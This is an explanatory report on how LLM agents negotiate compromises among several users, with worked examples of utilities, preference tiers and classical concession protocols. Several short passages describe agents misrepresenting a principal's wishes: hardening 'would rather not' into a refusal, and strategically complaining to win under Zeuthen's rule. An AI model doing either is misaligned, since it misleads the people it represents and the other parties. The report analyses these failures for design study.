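# How LLM agents negotiate compromises between users, and what concession rules do to the deal

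## Agents that negotiate for different users

In automated negotiation, computer programs bargain on behalf of people or organisations. The newest of these programs run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and make their offers in ordinary written language. Such a program may haggle over the price of a used bicycle, or negotiate with other programs to agree on a single plan for a group of people who want different things.

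Suppose three friends, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are planning a weekend by the sea together. Each has privately told their own AI assistant what they want. Ana is set on taking the train, would quite like to camp, and would rather not eat seafood. Ben is coming for the seafood and would prefer to drive. Chloe needs a hotel bed, likes pizza and refuses to take a night bus. The three assistants have to agree on one plan, but no plan gives everyone everything they asked for.

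### From wishes to deals

Each of these assistants is an LLM agent, a language model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks. Bhatia's *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (2026) explains that a chatbot can draft an email, while an agent can also look up the facts and send it. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* by Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), developers usually give the model a memory, a way to plan, tools such as web search, and a profile that describes the agent's role. The model receives Ana's wishes as text, along with its other instructions. Her wishes influence what the model writes during the talks but don't change the model itself, so the negotiation depends heavily on how it interprets a phrase like "would rather not".

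An agent's principal, a term from economics, is the person it negotiates for, so Ana is the principal of Ana's agent. The issues are the matters the friends have to settle, here transport, dinner and lodging. A deal, such as "train, pizza, hotel", settles every issue. An offer is a deal that one agent proposes to the others.

Researchers compare deals by each person's utility, the number of points a deal is worth to that person. The points below are invented for the three friends. Large numbers stand for firm wishes (must or reject) and small numbers for mild ones (prefer or avoid).

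| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport: train | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Transport: car | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Transport: night bus | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Dinner: seafood | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Dinner: pizza | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lodging: hotel | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Lodging: campsite | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three means of transport, two dinners and two kinds of lodging make twelve possible deals. A person's utility for a deal is the sum of three numbers from that person's column. Train, seafood and hotel come to 2 points for Ana (3 for the train, minus 1 for the seafood), 3 for Ben and 3 for Chloe. Adding up points assumes that the issues do not affect one another, but on a real trip a car is worth more to someone sleeping at a remote campsite.

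A person's no-deal value is what that person gets if the talks fail. For the three friends it is zero, because they would stay at home. If Ben had a standing invitation to go fishing with his brother, his no-deal value would be higher, and his agent could reasonably refuse more offers.

A deal is undominated, or Pareto efficient, if no other deal would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Car, pizza and campsite fails this test because all three friends would be better off with train, seafood and hotel. It still looks like a fair compromise, since it grants each friend one mild wish and is worth exactly 1 point to each. Seven of the twelve deals are undominated, but some of those seven are bad for somebody. Car, seafood and hotel is worth 4 to Ben, 3 to Chloe and −1 to Ana. It is undominated because any change that would help Ana would leave Ben or Chloe worse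 off, but Ana's agent should still turn it down, since she would do better staying at home.

### Splitting a price and trading across issues

Many negotiations are only about price. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had agents based on its Claude models buy and sell its employees' belongings. The seller's agent asked $75 for a used folding bicycle, and the buyer's agent offered $55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent agreed. Any other price would have helped one side at the other's expense. When price is the only issue, the parties can therefore waste value only by failing to agree on a price that both prefer to no deal.

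When there are several issues, the parties can also agree on a wasteful deal, as the friends would with the car, pizza and campsite. They can do better by trading. Ana loses 2 points by giving up the campsite and accepting seafood, but gains 3 from the train. Ben gives up the car for seafood, losing 1 point and gaining 3. Chloe gives up pizza for a hotel bed, also losing 1 and gaining 3. Negotiation scholars call this logrolling, which means yielding on what matters less to you in return for what matters more. It works only because the friends have different priorities. If all three cared only about transport and disagreed about it, they would have nothing to trade.

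Research games usually involve more issues. The one in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) has five, with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. Language models play the parties, who negotiate over matters such as workforce transition and noise controls. In one party's briefing, the best option on noise controls is worth 44 points and the next best 27. On another issue the top two options are worth 10 and 8, and on a third two options tie at 10. An agent with this briefing can accept the next option on the last two issues while losing 2 points at most, but it should ask for a lot in return for doing so on noise controls, where it would lose 17.

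In each round of that game, one party proposes a full deal. The first proposal to pass ends the negotiation, and a failed one commits no one to anything. Proposing full deals makes it easier to trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. If the three friends made a final decision on dinner first, Ana's agent would have to decide about the seafood before anyone had promised her the train.

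Unlike the reader, Ben's agent cannot see Ana's column of points. It has to infer from her agent's messages that the train is worth more to her than the dinner, and those messages may be vague or slanted.

### Who talks to whom

Agents can bargain directly with each other, each for its own principal. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) proposes an exchange where personal agents can do this. An agent that needs something sends out a call for proposals with a deadline, the others reply with offers, and the first agent accepts one and rejects the rest. Depending on the policy, it may close the call early or have to wait until every offer is in. The exchange also supports alternating offers, in which two agents trade counterproposals until they agree or stop. The paper is more a design for the infrastructure of such talks than a study of how language models bargain, because the agents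 in its prototype are short Python scripts. The agents in *Project Deal* were real language models. They posted offers in plain English in a Slack channel, with no set protocol, and closed deals without going back to their principals for approval.

The other arrangement uses a single coordinator. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark for planning group trips, places one agent in a group chat with several travellers. The agent asks them about their private preferences and, when these clash, can ask a particular traveller to compromise. The travellers are user simulators, language models instructed to play people with given preferences, so researchers can run many trips without recruiting real tourists. In the friends' case, one planning agent would ask the simulator playing Ana whether she could live with seafood, then decide what to propose to the group.

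A coordinator has several principals at once, which is an unusual position for a language model. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that the usual training format has one "user" role, so that messages from different people end up in a single stream with names attached. They distinguish true multi-user service from cases where one person sets the goal and others merely supply information. An assistant that asks Ben and Chloe when they are free in order to suit Ana still has one principal. Once all three count, the agent has to weigh their utilities against each other. Yang and colleagues write its task as choosing the action *a* that maximises

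w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

where U₁ is the first user's utility, w₁ is the weight given to that user, and *a* must respect fixed rules, for example about whose private information the agent may pass on to whom.

The best deal under this formula depends on the weights. If the three friends count equally, it is train, seafood and hotel, with a total of 8 points. If Ben's points count four times as much as the others', it is car, seafood and hotel, which leaves Ana worse off than staying at home. The formula doesn't prevent this, so a coordinator needs a separate rule that no one may end up below their no-deal value, or each user needs the right to refuse.

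The two arrangements also spread information differently. Ana's own agent has her list and whatever the other agents choose to tell it. A coordinator may hold more private information than any of the friends, which makes it easier to find good trades but also to leak that information. A coordinator also cannot take Ana's side, so only Ana or whatever stands in for her can argue for her train.

Users can also do more or less of the negotiating themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of agent: advisors suggest a move, coaches comment on the user's own negotiating, and delegates, like the friends' assistants, act without asking for approval at each step.

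### From hand-written programs to products

Older software agents followed beliefs, goals and plans that programmers had written out, as Bădică and colleagues describe. According to *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), researchers trained negotiating programs directly on human dialogue in 2017, and in 2018 others separated the choice of strategy from the wording of the message. A language model can now choose the strategy and word the message from a page of written instructions.

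By late 2026, companies were selling such agents, though mostly for simpler jobs than the friends' trip. *Choose Your Agent* lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini Agent Mode as commercial delegates. Instinct, a personal agent reached by text message, phone or email, books flights, cancels subscriptions and buys goods. By the end of September, it was handling transactions worth more than $1 billion a year, about half of them for travel, according to Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026). Different people's agents have also begun to contact each other. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, quotes a man who had his Instinct ask his sister's Instinct for her Netflix code. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that businesses already use agents to negotiate contracts with suppliers.

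In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent then traded with a budget of $100. Anthropic noted that it did not think agents in the real world should leave people out of the loop so completely. In its follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices each had a short chat with Claude about their taste in reading, and then an agent traded books for them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) called an increase in real-world dealings between agents "imminent". The article describes agents as efficient when they can use one another like tools, with clear inputs and outputs, but prone to stumble when they meet as peers with goals of their own, which is the situation in a negotiation.

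There is less evidence on what rules such agents should follow. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays an October report in the Financial Times that Anthropic was consulting law firms on how an agent should represent a client, in matters from haggling to pay offers. The report rests on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company has reportedly explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. How often the agent should check back with the user during the talks is also an open question, according to the report.

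### Giving in and holding out

An agent can fail its principal by over-conceding, which means giving up more of the principal's utility than a deal required, or giving it up for nothing in return. Suppose Ben's agent opens with car, seafood and hotel, and Ana's agent accepts at once to keep things friendly. Ana loses her train, gets a dinner she dislikes and would have been better off staying at home. The failure is harder to spot if her agent settles for car, pizza and campsite. She gains a point and may well be content, without learning that a deal worth 2 to her was available and that her friends would have preferred it too.

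An agent can also make the opposite mistake and block a good deal. Ana said that she would rather not eat seafood. If her agent tells the others that she will not eat it, it turns a flexible wish into a fixed demand, which this report terms preference hardening. With the train and a pizza dinner, Ben's utility is 0, so he gains nothing by coming. If he drops out and the trip collapses, Ana loses 2 points and Ben and Chloe lose 3 each, although Ana's dislike of seafood was worth only 1 point to her. Both failures can also occur with a coordinator. When it asks whether Ana could manage without the train, her stand-in may agree immediately, or may refuse that and every other request.

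Telling the agent to be tougher or more accommodating does not fix both problems. A tougher agent would refuse car, seafood and hotel, as it should, but it might also refuse train, seafood and hotel, which includes the same dinner. To refuse the first deal and accept the second, Ana's agent needs the information that she would give up her choice of dinner to get the train, but not the train to get the hotel.

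## Must, prefer, avoid and reject as points and as constraints

An agent can tell which wishes to trade away if each wish is labelled by strength. *GroupTravelBench*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Renmin University of China and Alibaba, gives every simulated traveller a table of wishes and assigns each wish to one of four preference tiers: must and reject, which are strong, and prefer and avoid, which are weak.

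| Tier | How a traveller might put it | Plan includes it | Plan leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must | "I must take a flight" | +2 | 0 |
| Prefer | "If possible, I would prefer to fly" | +1 | 0 |
| Avoid | "I'd rather not, but I can live with it" | −1 | 0 |
| Reject | "Absolutely not" | −2 | 0 |

The positive tiers (must and prefer) can only add points, and the negative tiers (avoid and reject) can only subtract them, because the designers regard fulfilling a wish as a bonus and violating a taboo as a failure. "Must" is therefore weaker than in conversation, where someone who says "I must take the train" usually means that they will not come otherwise. In the benchmark, taking the train earns that person 2 points and not taking it loses none. The designers test separately whether a plan is valid, but only on practical matters such as opening hours and a hotel for every night, so a plan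 can ignore every must in the group and still pass. Since the agent is instructed to maximise the group's total, it should drop a must whenever doing so gains more than 2 points elsewhere.

An average traveller has about 23 graded wishes. For sights and food, the strong tiers (must and reject) contain specific names, while the weak tiers (prefer and avoid) mostly contain categories. A traveller might insist on the Forbidden City, refuse hotpot and mildly prefer museums to theme parks. The designers argue that people name a place or a dish when they care about it and otherwise speak in general terms. Wishes about hotels use only the weak tiers. The budget, sights per day and active hours each have a ceiling. A plan loses 2 points for exceeding a ceiling and earns nothing for staying under it.

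### Eight plans for three friends

Ana, Ben and Chloe are planning a second trip. They have to choose between a train and a flight, between hotpot and noodles for dinner, and between a museum and the beach for their one free afternoon. If they cannot agree, they again stay at home, which is worth zero to each of them.

| Issue | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train or flight | must train | avoid train | prefer flight |
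| Hotpot or noodles | avoid hotpot | must hotpot | reject hotpot |
| Museum or beach | prefer museum | prefer beach | must museum |

With the benchmark's points, the eight possible plans come out as follows.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, hotpot, museum | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Train, hotpot, beach | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Train, noodles, museum | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Train, noodles, beach | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
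| Flight, hotpot, museum | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Flight, hotpot, beach | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Flight, noodles, museum | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Flight, noodles, beach | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A plan with the train, noodles and the museum gives Ana 2 points for the train and 1 for the museum. Ben loses 1 point for the train and gains nothing, since the plan has neither hotpot nor the beach. Chloe gets 2 points for the museum and none for the absence of hotpot. The total of 4 is the highest available, but replacing the train with a flight gives the same total. If nobody may end up below their no-deal value, the flight plan wins, because the train plan leaves Ben worse off than staying at home.

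The plans tie only because a must counts exactly twice as much as a prefer or an avoid. The train plan grants two musts, and its one prefer and one breached avoid cancel out. The flight plan grants one must and two prefers. If a must counted for 3 points, the train plan would win by 6 to 5. At 1.5 points, the flight plan would win by 3.5 to 3. Nothing the friends have said settles which weight is right.

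Agents that bargain with numbers often face this difficulty. In *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*, Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024) point out that people find it easier to rank outcomes than to put numbers on them, and that turning a ranking into numbers takes "non-trivial assumptions". They study a two-party procedure that needs only rankings. The parties take turns proposing outcomes, without repeating any earlier proposal, and if they reject all the others, the last outcome left becomes the deal. Two of the friends could rank eight plans without much trouble, but nobody could rank every itinerary for a week. The procedure also assumes that both parties prefer any deal to none, which is not true of Ben.

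### Conditions, priorities or points

The strictest reading of the tiers treats must and reject as hard constraints, which every plan has to meet. No plan for the three friends can do so, because Ben's must and Chloe's reject both concern hotpot, and either dinner breaks one of them. This result locates the problem, since dinner is the only issue on which two strong wishes clash. But an agent that stopped there would keep everyone at home, although five of the eight plans leave nobody worse off than staying home. The benchmark's designers limited clashes between a must and a reject over transport to 5 of 650 tasks to keep the tasks feasible, which suggests they had hard constraints in mind. Under their own scoring, however, such a clash lowers the score but never makes a task impossible.

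Strict priority is less drastic. It compares the strong wishes first, and the weak ones only if the strong ones tie. Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014), in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, work out several rules of this kind for a single person weighing pros and cons. In one example, Luc is choosing between two holidays. The first has one strong pro, its gorgeous landscapes, and two strong cons, a high price and an airline that nobody trusts. The second has one strong con, its location in a non-democratic region, and three weak pros, a tennis court, a pool and a disco. Under the paper's Lexi rule, the landscapes cancel one of the first holiday's strong cons, which leaves each holiday with one. The second holiday then wins on its weak pros.

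The benchmark's points lead to the same choice, by 1 to −2. The two methods give different answers if the first holiday has a decent airline. Its one strong pro then cancels its one strong con, while the other holiday has an uncancelled strong con, so under strict priority Luc should choose the landscapes. With points he should still choose the pool and the disco, by 1 to 0, because three weak pros outweigh one strong con.

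For the friends, strict priority breaks the tie in favour of the train. If the agent pools everyone's wishes, the plan with the train, noodles and museum grants two musts and breaches no reject, for a net score of two strong wishes. Replacing noodles with hotpot gives the same net score, with three musts granted and one reject breached, but does worse on the weak wishes. The flight plan comes third because it grants only one must, and weak wishes can't make up the difference. The winning plan affects only one of Ben's wishes, his preference to avoid the train, and goes against it.

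Strict priority is itself a points system, but one with much bigger steps, as Dubois and colleagues prove. If there are *n* pros and cons in all, it is enough to make each one worth *n* times as much as one on the level below. A set of pros with *a* weak and *b* strong members then has the value

*a* · *n* + *b* · *n*²

and the value of the cons, computed in the same way, comes off it. The friends have nine graded wishes between them, so a strong wish would have to count nine times as much as a weak one. For a single traveller with 23 wishes, the ratio would be 23 to 1. At the benchmark's 2 to 1, a handful of mild preferences can easily outvote a must.

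Whether one reject should outweigh any number of avoids, as it does under strict priority, is a matter of judgement. Suppose that the hotpot and noodle restaurants are closed, and the friends must choose between a buffet that Ana and Ben would each rather avoid and a grill that Chloe rejects. Either restaurant loses the group 2 points. Most groups would probably choose the buffet, as strict priority requires. But strict priority would also require the buffet if twenty people wanted to avoid it. And for someone travelling alone, it would rank a week of hotels and dinners she would rather avoid above a good week that included one visit to a temple on her reject list.

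Psychologists have some evidence that individuals choose by something like strict priority. Dubois and colleagues cite work suggesting that people consider a few salient reasons rather than adding everything up. In the best-known account, a rule of thumb called Take the Best, a person goes through the reasons from the most important down and stops at the first one on which the options differ. The Lexi rule gives the same result when no two reasons are equally important. This evidence is about how one person decides, so it does not settle how much reluctance from Ana and Ben should outweigh Chloe's refusal.

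Another method puts dislikes before likes. Some researchers first look for the plans that violate the fewest and least serious dislikes, and let likes decide only among those. No combination of likes can then make up for a dislike. Flying and eating noodles violates nobody's "avoid" or "reject", and the museum satisfies more likes than the beach, so the friends would fly, eat noodles and see the museum. But the method is very cautious. Under it, Lucy, another of the paper's characters, would stay at home rather than spend the summer at her brother's idyllic estate on the Riviera, where the only drawback is a mildly annoying sister-in-law.

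Sometimes it may be better not to decide. One of the paper's rules is like Lexi but does not let a strong pro cancel a strong con within the same option. Under this rule, Luc's original two holidays are incomparable, which Dubois and colleagues distinguish from being equally good. Someone who finds two options equally good can toss a coin, whereas Luc will have something to regret either way. An agent in such a case has a good reason to go back and ask its principal.

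### An allergy on the reject list

Suppose Chloe rejects hotpot because she is allergic to the shellfish in the broth. In the points table, the plan with the flight, hotpot and museum is still worth 1 to her, because the museum offsets the hotpot and the flight adds a point. The plan therefore ranks above staying at home, even though it includes an allergic reaction. Strict priority gives the same ranking, because her must and her reject cancel at the strong level and the flight then decides the result.

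Hard constraints would protect her, but they would also turn Ana's train and Ben's hotpot into conditions. *Bipolar Preference Problems* (Bistarelli, Pini and colleagues, 2007) describes a scale that can protect her without doing that. It starts from soft constraints, a standard technique for finding the least bad solution when a program cannot satisfy every demand. Soft constraints can express only dislikes, because the best possible score means no complaints and each further complaint can only lower it. The paper therefore gives likes a separate scale, on which each further like can only raise the score, and joins the two scales at indifference.

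A program can then let likes compensate for dislikes, most simply by adding their scores. The lowest score can be minus infinity, and if the strongest possible like cannot offset it, no weaker like can. An agent could assign minus infinity to conflicts with Chloe's allergy and score her other wishes with ordinary points. This would rule out all four hotpot plans, whatever else they offered.

Treating the allergy as a constraint instead of a points penalty also changes which plans are wasteful. In the points table, the plan with train, hotpot and museum dominates the one with train, noodles and beach, because it is just as good for Ana and Chloe and better for Ben. This holds only if a museum can make up for hotpot. With the allergy at minus infinity, the plan with train, noodles and beach is no longer dominated, and an agent would be wrong to discard it as inefficient.

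The same scale can also cover combinations. In the paper's example, a car buyer likes convertibles (20 points), red cars (10) and diesel engines (10), but does not want a diesel convertible (−20). A red diesel convertible is therefore worth 20 points, and a red petrol convertible is worth 30. The benchmark applies the four tiers only to single options, so Ana could not use them to say that she is happy with either the train or a late dinner, but not with both on the same day.

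### What counts as zero

Ana can say that she must take the train or that she refuses to fly, and Bistarelli and colleagues show that this kind of rewording can reverse a ranking of plans. In their example, one plan satisfies likes worth 2 and 1, and another satisfies likes worth 2.4 and 0.5. Likes are added together, so the first plan wins by 3 to 2.9. They then restate each like as an equally strong dislike of its absence, and only a plan's worst dislike counts. The first plan lacks what the second provides, so its worst dislike is 2.4. The second plan's worst dislike is 2, so the second plan now wins.

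*GroupTravelBench* adds up likes and dislikes in the same way, so when there are only two options, rewording "must train" as "reject flight" cannot change which plan has the highest total. It does lower Ana's score for every plan by 2 points, since she gets 2 for the train and 0 for the plane with "must train", but 0 and −2 with "reject flight". Her score for the plan with the flight, noodles and museum therefore falls from 1 to −1. If her no-deal value is 0 and her agent turns down anything below it, the agent will accept that plan under the first wording and refuse it under the second.

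Dubois and colleagues note that ordinary utility theory has no fixed zero, because adding the same number to every outcome's utility leaves a person's choices unchanged. A model needs a neutral point to represent an option as good or bad in itself, not merely better or worse than another. The tiers supply a neutral point, but that point depends on phrasing. Before it relies on the sign of a score, Ana's agent would do well to ask her whether she would rather stay at home than fly.

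### A budget that is slightly too small

Ceilings raise a different problem, because a plan can exceed them by a little or a lot. One of the benchmark's sample travellers, a boyfriend on a seven-day trip to Haikou, Sanya and Wanning, wants to spend at most 6,800 yuan. A plan that costs him 6,801 yuan loses 2 points, the same as one that costs 12,000. Adding one more sight from his must list makes up for the loss in either case. Once a plan is over the limit, the score gives the agent no reason to economise. A hard constraint would have the opposite problem, because it would rule out an otherwise perfect trip that was 1 yuan over the limit.

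Older work on automated negotiation dealt with such cases by letting a plan partly meet a demand. In *A fuzzy constraint based model for bilateral, multi-issue negotiations in semi-competitive environments* (Luo, Jennings and colleagues, 2003), a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate over a product with several features. In the paper's example, an international student is looking for a room in Britain. A room 25 minutes' walk from the university for £300 a month is a little too far away and costs more than he would like, but it partly meets both demands. Each of his demands is a fuzzy constraint, which an offer satisfies to a degree between 0 (not at all) and 1 (completely).

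The demands also have priorities. If *s* is the degree to which an offer satisfies a demand, and *p* is the demand's priority divided by the highest priority on the list, the demand receives the score

1 − *p*(1 − *s*)

and the offer as a whole is only as good as its lowest score. In a worked example, an offer satisfies four demands to the degrees 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.65, and their priorities are 10, 9, 8 and 7. The scores are 0.8, 0.91, 0.68 and 0.755, so the offer is worth 0.68. The low priorities of the last two demands soften their shortfalls.

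An offer that completely fails the highest-priority demand scores 0, so that demand works like a hard constraint. The seller can add a gift to make an offer more attractive, but a gift can't make up for a score of 0. An offer that completely fails a demand with half the top priority still scores 0.5. Suppose that musts and rejects have the top priority, and prefers and avoids have half of it. Two breached avoids then give a score of 0.5, the same as one, so breached avoids never add up to a breached reject.

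Twenty breached avoids also give 0.5, because only the lowest score counts. Fuzzy constraints don't help the three friends with their dinner either. An unmet must or a breached reject scores 0, and each of the eight plans contains at least one of these for somebody. The method is useful where an offer can partly satisfy a constraint, as with money, distance or time. For example, the boyfriend's satisfaction could be 1 up to 6,800 yuan and then fall gradually to 0 at 8,500. His agent would then have a reason to prefer a plan for 6,900 yuan to one for 8,000.

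Each of the student's demands also has a limit on how far his agent may loosen it. The agent might first ask for a room within 15 minutes' walk and later settle for 25. It loosens the least important demands first. The four tiers contain no such limit. An agent that reads "must stay under 6,800 yuan" learns that the ceiling matters a great deal, but not whether 6,900 would be a minor problem or a serious one.

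### Reading a tier from tone

In the benchmark, only the user simulators are told which tier each wish belongs to. The agent has to infer it from the chat, where the simulators may not name the tiers and have to express them through tone. For a must, a simulator uses phrases such as "my bottom line", and for a reject it might say it "would rather die". A prefer becomes "I'd quite like", and an avoid becomes "try to avoid". The agent's instructions contain a similar list of phrases, with a warning that misclassifying wishes significantly affects the score. Avoid and reject are the hardest pair to tell apart because they are close in meaning, although violating a reject loses twice as many points. The simulators are therefore told to speak mildly about an avoid and firmly about a reject.

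The agent and the simulators therefore share a code that real travellers have never seen. A polite guest with a nut allergy may say that she would rather not have the cake, and an enthusiast may say that he absolutely has to see a museum that matters little to him. Both lists, which the paper prints in English translation, also put "forget it" under avoid, though to many English speakers "Hotpot? Forget it" would sound more like a reject. Even when the agent correctly recognises an "absolutely not", it cannot tell whether the reason is taste, religion or an allergy, so it has to ask before it knows whether the wish is negotiable.

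If the agent mistakes Chloe's reject for an avoid, every hotpot plan looks 1 point better for her than it is. Four plans now appear to tie at 4 points. One of them, train, hotpot and museum, seems to be worth 2 to Ana, 1 to Ben and 1 to Chloe. A fair-minded agent would choose it because it is the only one of the four that seems to benefit all three. But its true value to Chloe is 0, and she is served a dish she has refused. The group loses 1 point out of 4, which understates the harm if she is allergic.

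The opposite mistake can leave the total unchanged. If the agent treats Chloe's mild preference for flying as a must, the plan with the flight, noodles and museum seems to be worth 5 points and beats the train plan. Its true total is 4, the same as the train plan's, but Ana's share falls from 3 points to 1. Chloe gains a point from the misunderstanding, so she has no reason to correct it.

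## Concessions and the classical rules for making them

Three of the eight plans for the friends' second trip are undominated and leave nobody worse off than staying at home. Each friend has a different favourite among the three, so each plan can be named after the friend who likes it most. Here, Chloe refuses hotpot because she dislikes it, not because she is allergic.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
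|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's plan: train, hotpot, museum | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's plan: flight, hotpot, museum | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chloe's plan: flight, noodles, museum | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If each agent keeps proposing its principal's favourite, the agents never agree and the friends stay at home. At least one agent has to make a concession, which can mean several things.

### What counts as a concession

Suppose Ana's agent stops offering Ana's plan and offers Ben's instead. Ana loses 2 points, and Ben and Chloe gain 1 each, so the group's total stays at 3. If the agent switches from Ana's plan to Chloe's, Ana and Ben lose 1 point each and Chloe gains 3, which raises the total to 4. Ana accepts less for herself in both cases, but only the switch to Ben's plan gives both of the others more.

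A move can also help someone else without making the agent's own user worse off. Suppose Ana's agent had opened with train, noodles and beach, which is worth 2 to Ana and nothing to the others. If it then switched to Ana's plan, Ben would gain a point and Ana would still have her 2. Ben might well call this a concession, although Ana has given up nothing.

Withdrawing a stated wish is different because it doesn't have to change the offer. Ana's agent could announce that she no longer minds hotpot and keep proposing the same plan, which would leave nobody better or worse off. But anyone who then scores the plan by her shortened list of wishes will credit her with 3 points instead of 2, even if she likes hotpot no more than before.

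Anyone who writes rules for concessions, or a cap on their number, therefore has to specify which of these moves count.

### The protocol for two agents

The textbook rules are the monotonic concession protocol, which Rosenschein and Zlotkin set out in 1994 for two agents. "Monotonic" means that offers move in one direction only. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, describes the steps:

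1. Both agents propose a deal at the same time. In the first round they may propose any deal.
2. They have an agreement if one agent's offer is worth at least as much to the other side as the other side's own offer. If this is true of both offers, they toss a coin.
3. Otherwise, each agent either repeats its offer or concedes. To concede, it must make a new offer that is strictly better for the other side than its last one.
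4. If both repeat their offers in the same round, the talks fail.

Under step 3, a new offer counts as a concession if it is better for the other side, regardless of how much the agent making it gives up. An agent therefore cannot return to an earlier offer, because that would be worse for the other side than its current one. The talks must end because the number of possible deals is finite and each concession rules some out. Until there is an agreement, an agent can always make a legal concession by adopting the other side's offer.

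Suppose Chloe drops out, which makes the beach a serious option again. The protocol assumes that no proposed deal leaves anyone below their no-deal value. Within that limit, Ana's agent does best to offer train, hotpot and museum, worth 2 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Ben's agent offers train, hotpot and beach, worth 1 to Ana and 2 to Ben. They agree on the train and the hotpot, so only the afternoon is in dispute. The protocol allows either agent to give way but doesn't specify which one should.

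### Who gives way

The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that the agent less willing to risk a breakdown should concede. He measured this willingness as

risk = (value of own offer − value of the other side's offer) / (value of own offer − no-deal value)

where all the values are those for the agent's own principal. The top line is what the principal loses by giving in, and the bottom line is what she loses if the talks fail. For Ana this is (2 − 1) / (2 − 0) = 0.5.

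The game theorist John Harsanyi later gave a reason for using this number. Ana can have 1 point for certain by accepting Ben's offer. If her agent insists on 2 points and Ben's agent refuses with probability *p*, she can expect 2(1 − *p*) points on average. Insisting is the better choice only while *p* is below 0.5. Her risk value is therefore the highest chance of failure her agent should accept.

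Ben's risk is also 0.5, and in a tie both agents are supposed to concede. Ana's agent then offers the beach and Ben's offers the museum. Each friend now does better under the other side's offer, so a coin toss settles it, and each can expect 1.5 points. But Ana's agent can predict this. If it repeats its offer while Ben's agent concedes, Ana gets 2 points for certain. If Ben's agent reasons the same way, neither agent concedes and both friends stay at home.

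Endriss notes that agents can randomise at this last step, but that doing so loses some efficiency. With these numbers, each agent should concede with probability two thirds. The trip then falls through one time in nine, and each friend gets about 1.33 points on average. The friends would do better by agreeing in advance to toss a coin.

Zeuthen's rule determines which agent concedes when their risks differ. Suppose Ana did not mind hotpot. The museum plan would be worth 3 to her and the beach plan 2, so her risk would fall to one third. Her agent would have to concede, and they would go to the beach. Ana would lose the museum because she would enjoy the rest of the trip more, which gives her more to lose if the negotiation breaks down. An agent can therefore do better under this rule by complaining about the dinner.

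If the no-deal values are zero, the agent whose offer has the lower product of the two principals' points has the lower risk. When Ana doesn't mind hotpot, the museum plan has the product 3 × 1 = 3 and the beach plan 2 × 2 = 4, so the agent proposing the museum plan concedes. In the original example both products are 2, so the risks are tied. *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining* (Dias and Vetschera, 2019) describes the result of this process as the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal with the highest product of gains over no deal. Multiplying all of Ana's points by ten would not change which deal this is, so the agents never have to decide how many of Ana's points are worth one of Ben's.

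A one-step procedure reaches the same result more quickly. Each agent names one deal, and the deal with the higher product wins, with a coin toss for ties. Endriss calls this much simpler than the concession protocol, and neither agent can gain by departing from the obvious strategy. He studies concessions anyway because they resemble how people negotiate.

A better alternative to a deal makes an agent less willing to concede. If Ana could spend the weekend with her sister instead, worth 0.5 to her, her risk would rise to 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, and Ben's agent would have to concede. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) reaches a similar result for an agent that knows only how likely the other side is to accept each offer.

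| Restaurant | Value to Bo | Chance that Ace accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Italian | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If Bo can make only one proposal and has nothing to eat at home, the best choice is fast food, with an expected value of 0.27. If Bo has a frozen meal worth 0.2, the best choice is sushi, with an expected value of 0.34. The same method shows how far Bo should concede when there is time for two proposals. Bo should propose sushi first in either case, followed by fast food if there is no frozen meal, or by Italian, a smaller concession, if there is one.

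### Three friends and a circle

Chloe's return rules out the beach again, leaving the agents with the three plans named after the friends. The agents can now agree only if one agent's offer is worth at least as much to each of the other principals as the offer from that principal's own agent, and none of the three favourites meets this condition.

Zeuthen's rule no longer helps. In one extension that Endriss discusses, each agent calculates its risk against the worst of the other offers. Ana would get 0 from Ben's plan, Ben 0 from Chloe's and Chloe 0 from Ana's, so all three have the maximum risk of 1. Comparing products fails too, because each plan is worth 0 to someone, so every product is 0. Endriss also suggests multiplying the points pair by pair and adding the results, which gives 2 for Ana's plan, 2 for Ben's and 3 for Chloe's. That favours Chloe, but only because of the scale of her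 points. Halving all of Chloe's points would put Ana's plan ahead.

A majority vote doesn't settle the matter either. Ben and Chloe prefer Ben's plan to Ana's, Ana and Chloe prefer Chloe's to Ben's, and Ana and Ben prefer Ana's to Chloe's, so every plan loses to one of the others. If the friends vote on two plans and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins.

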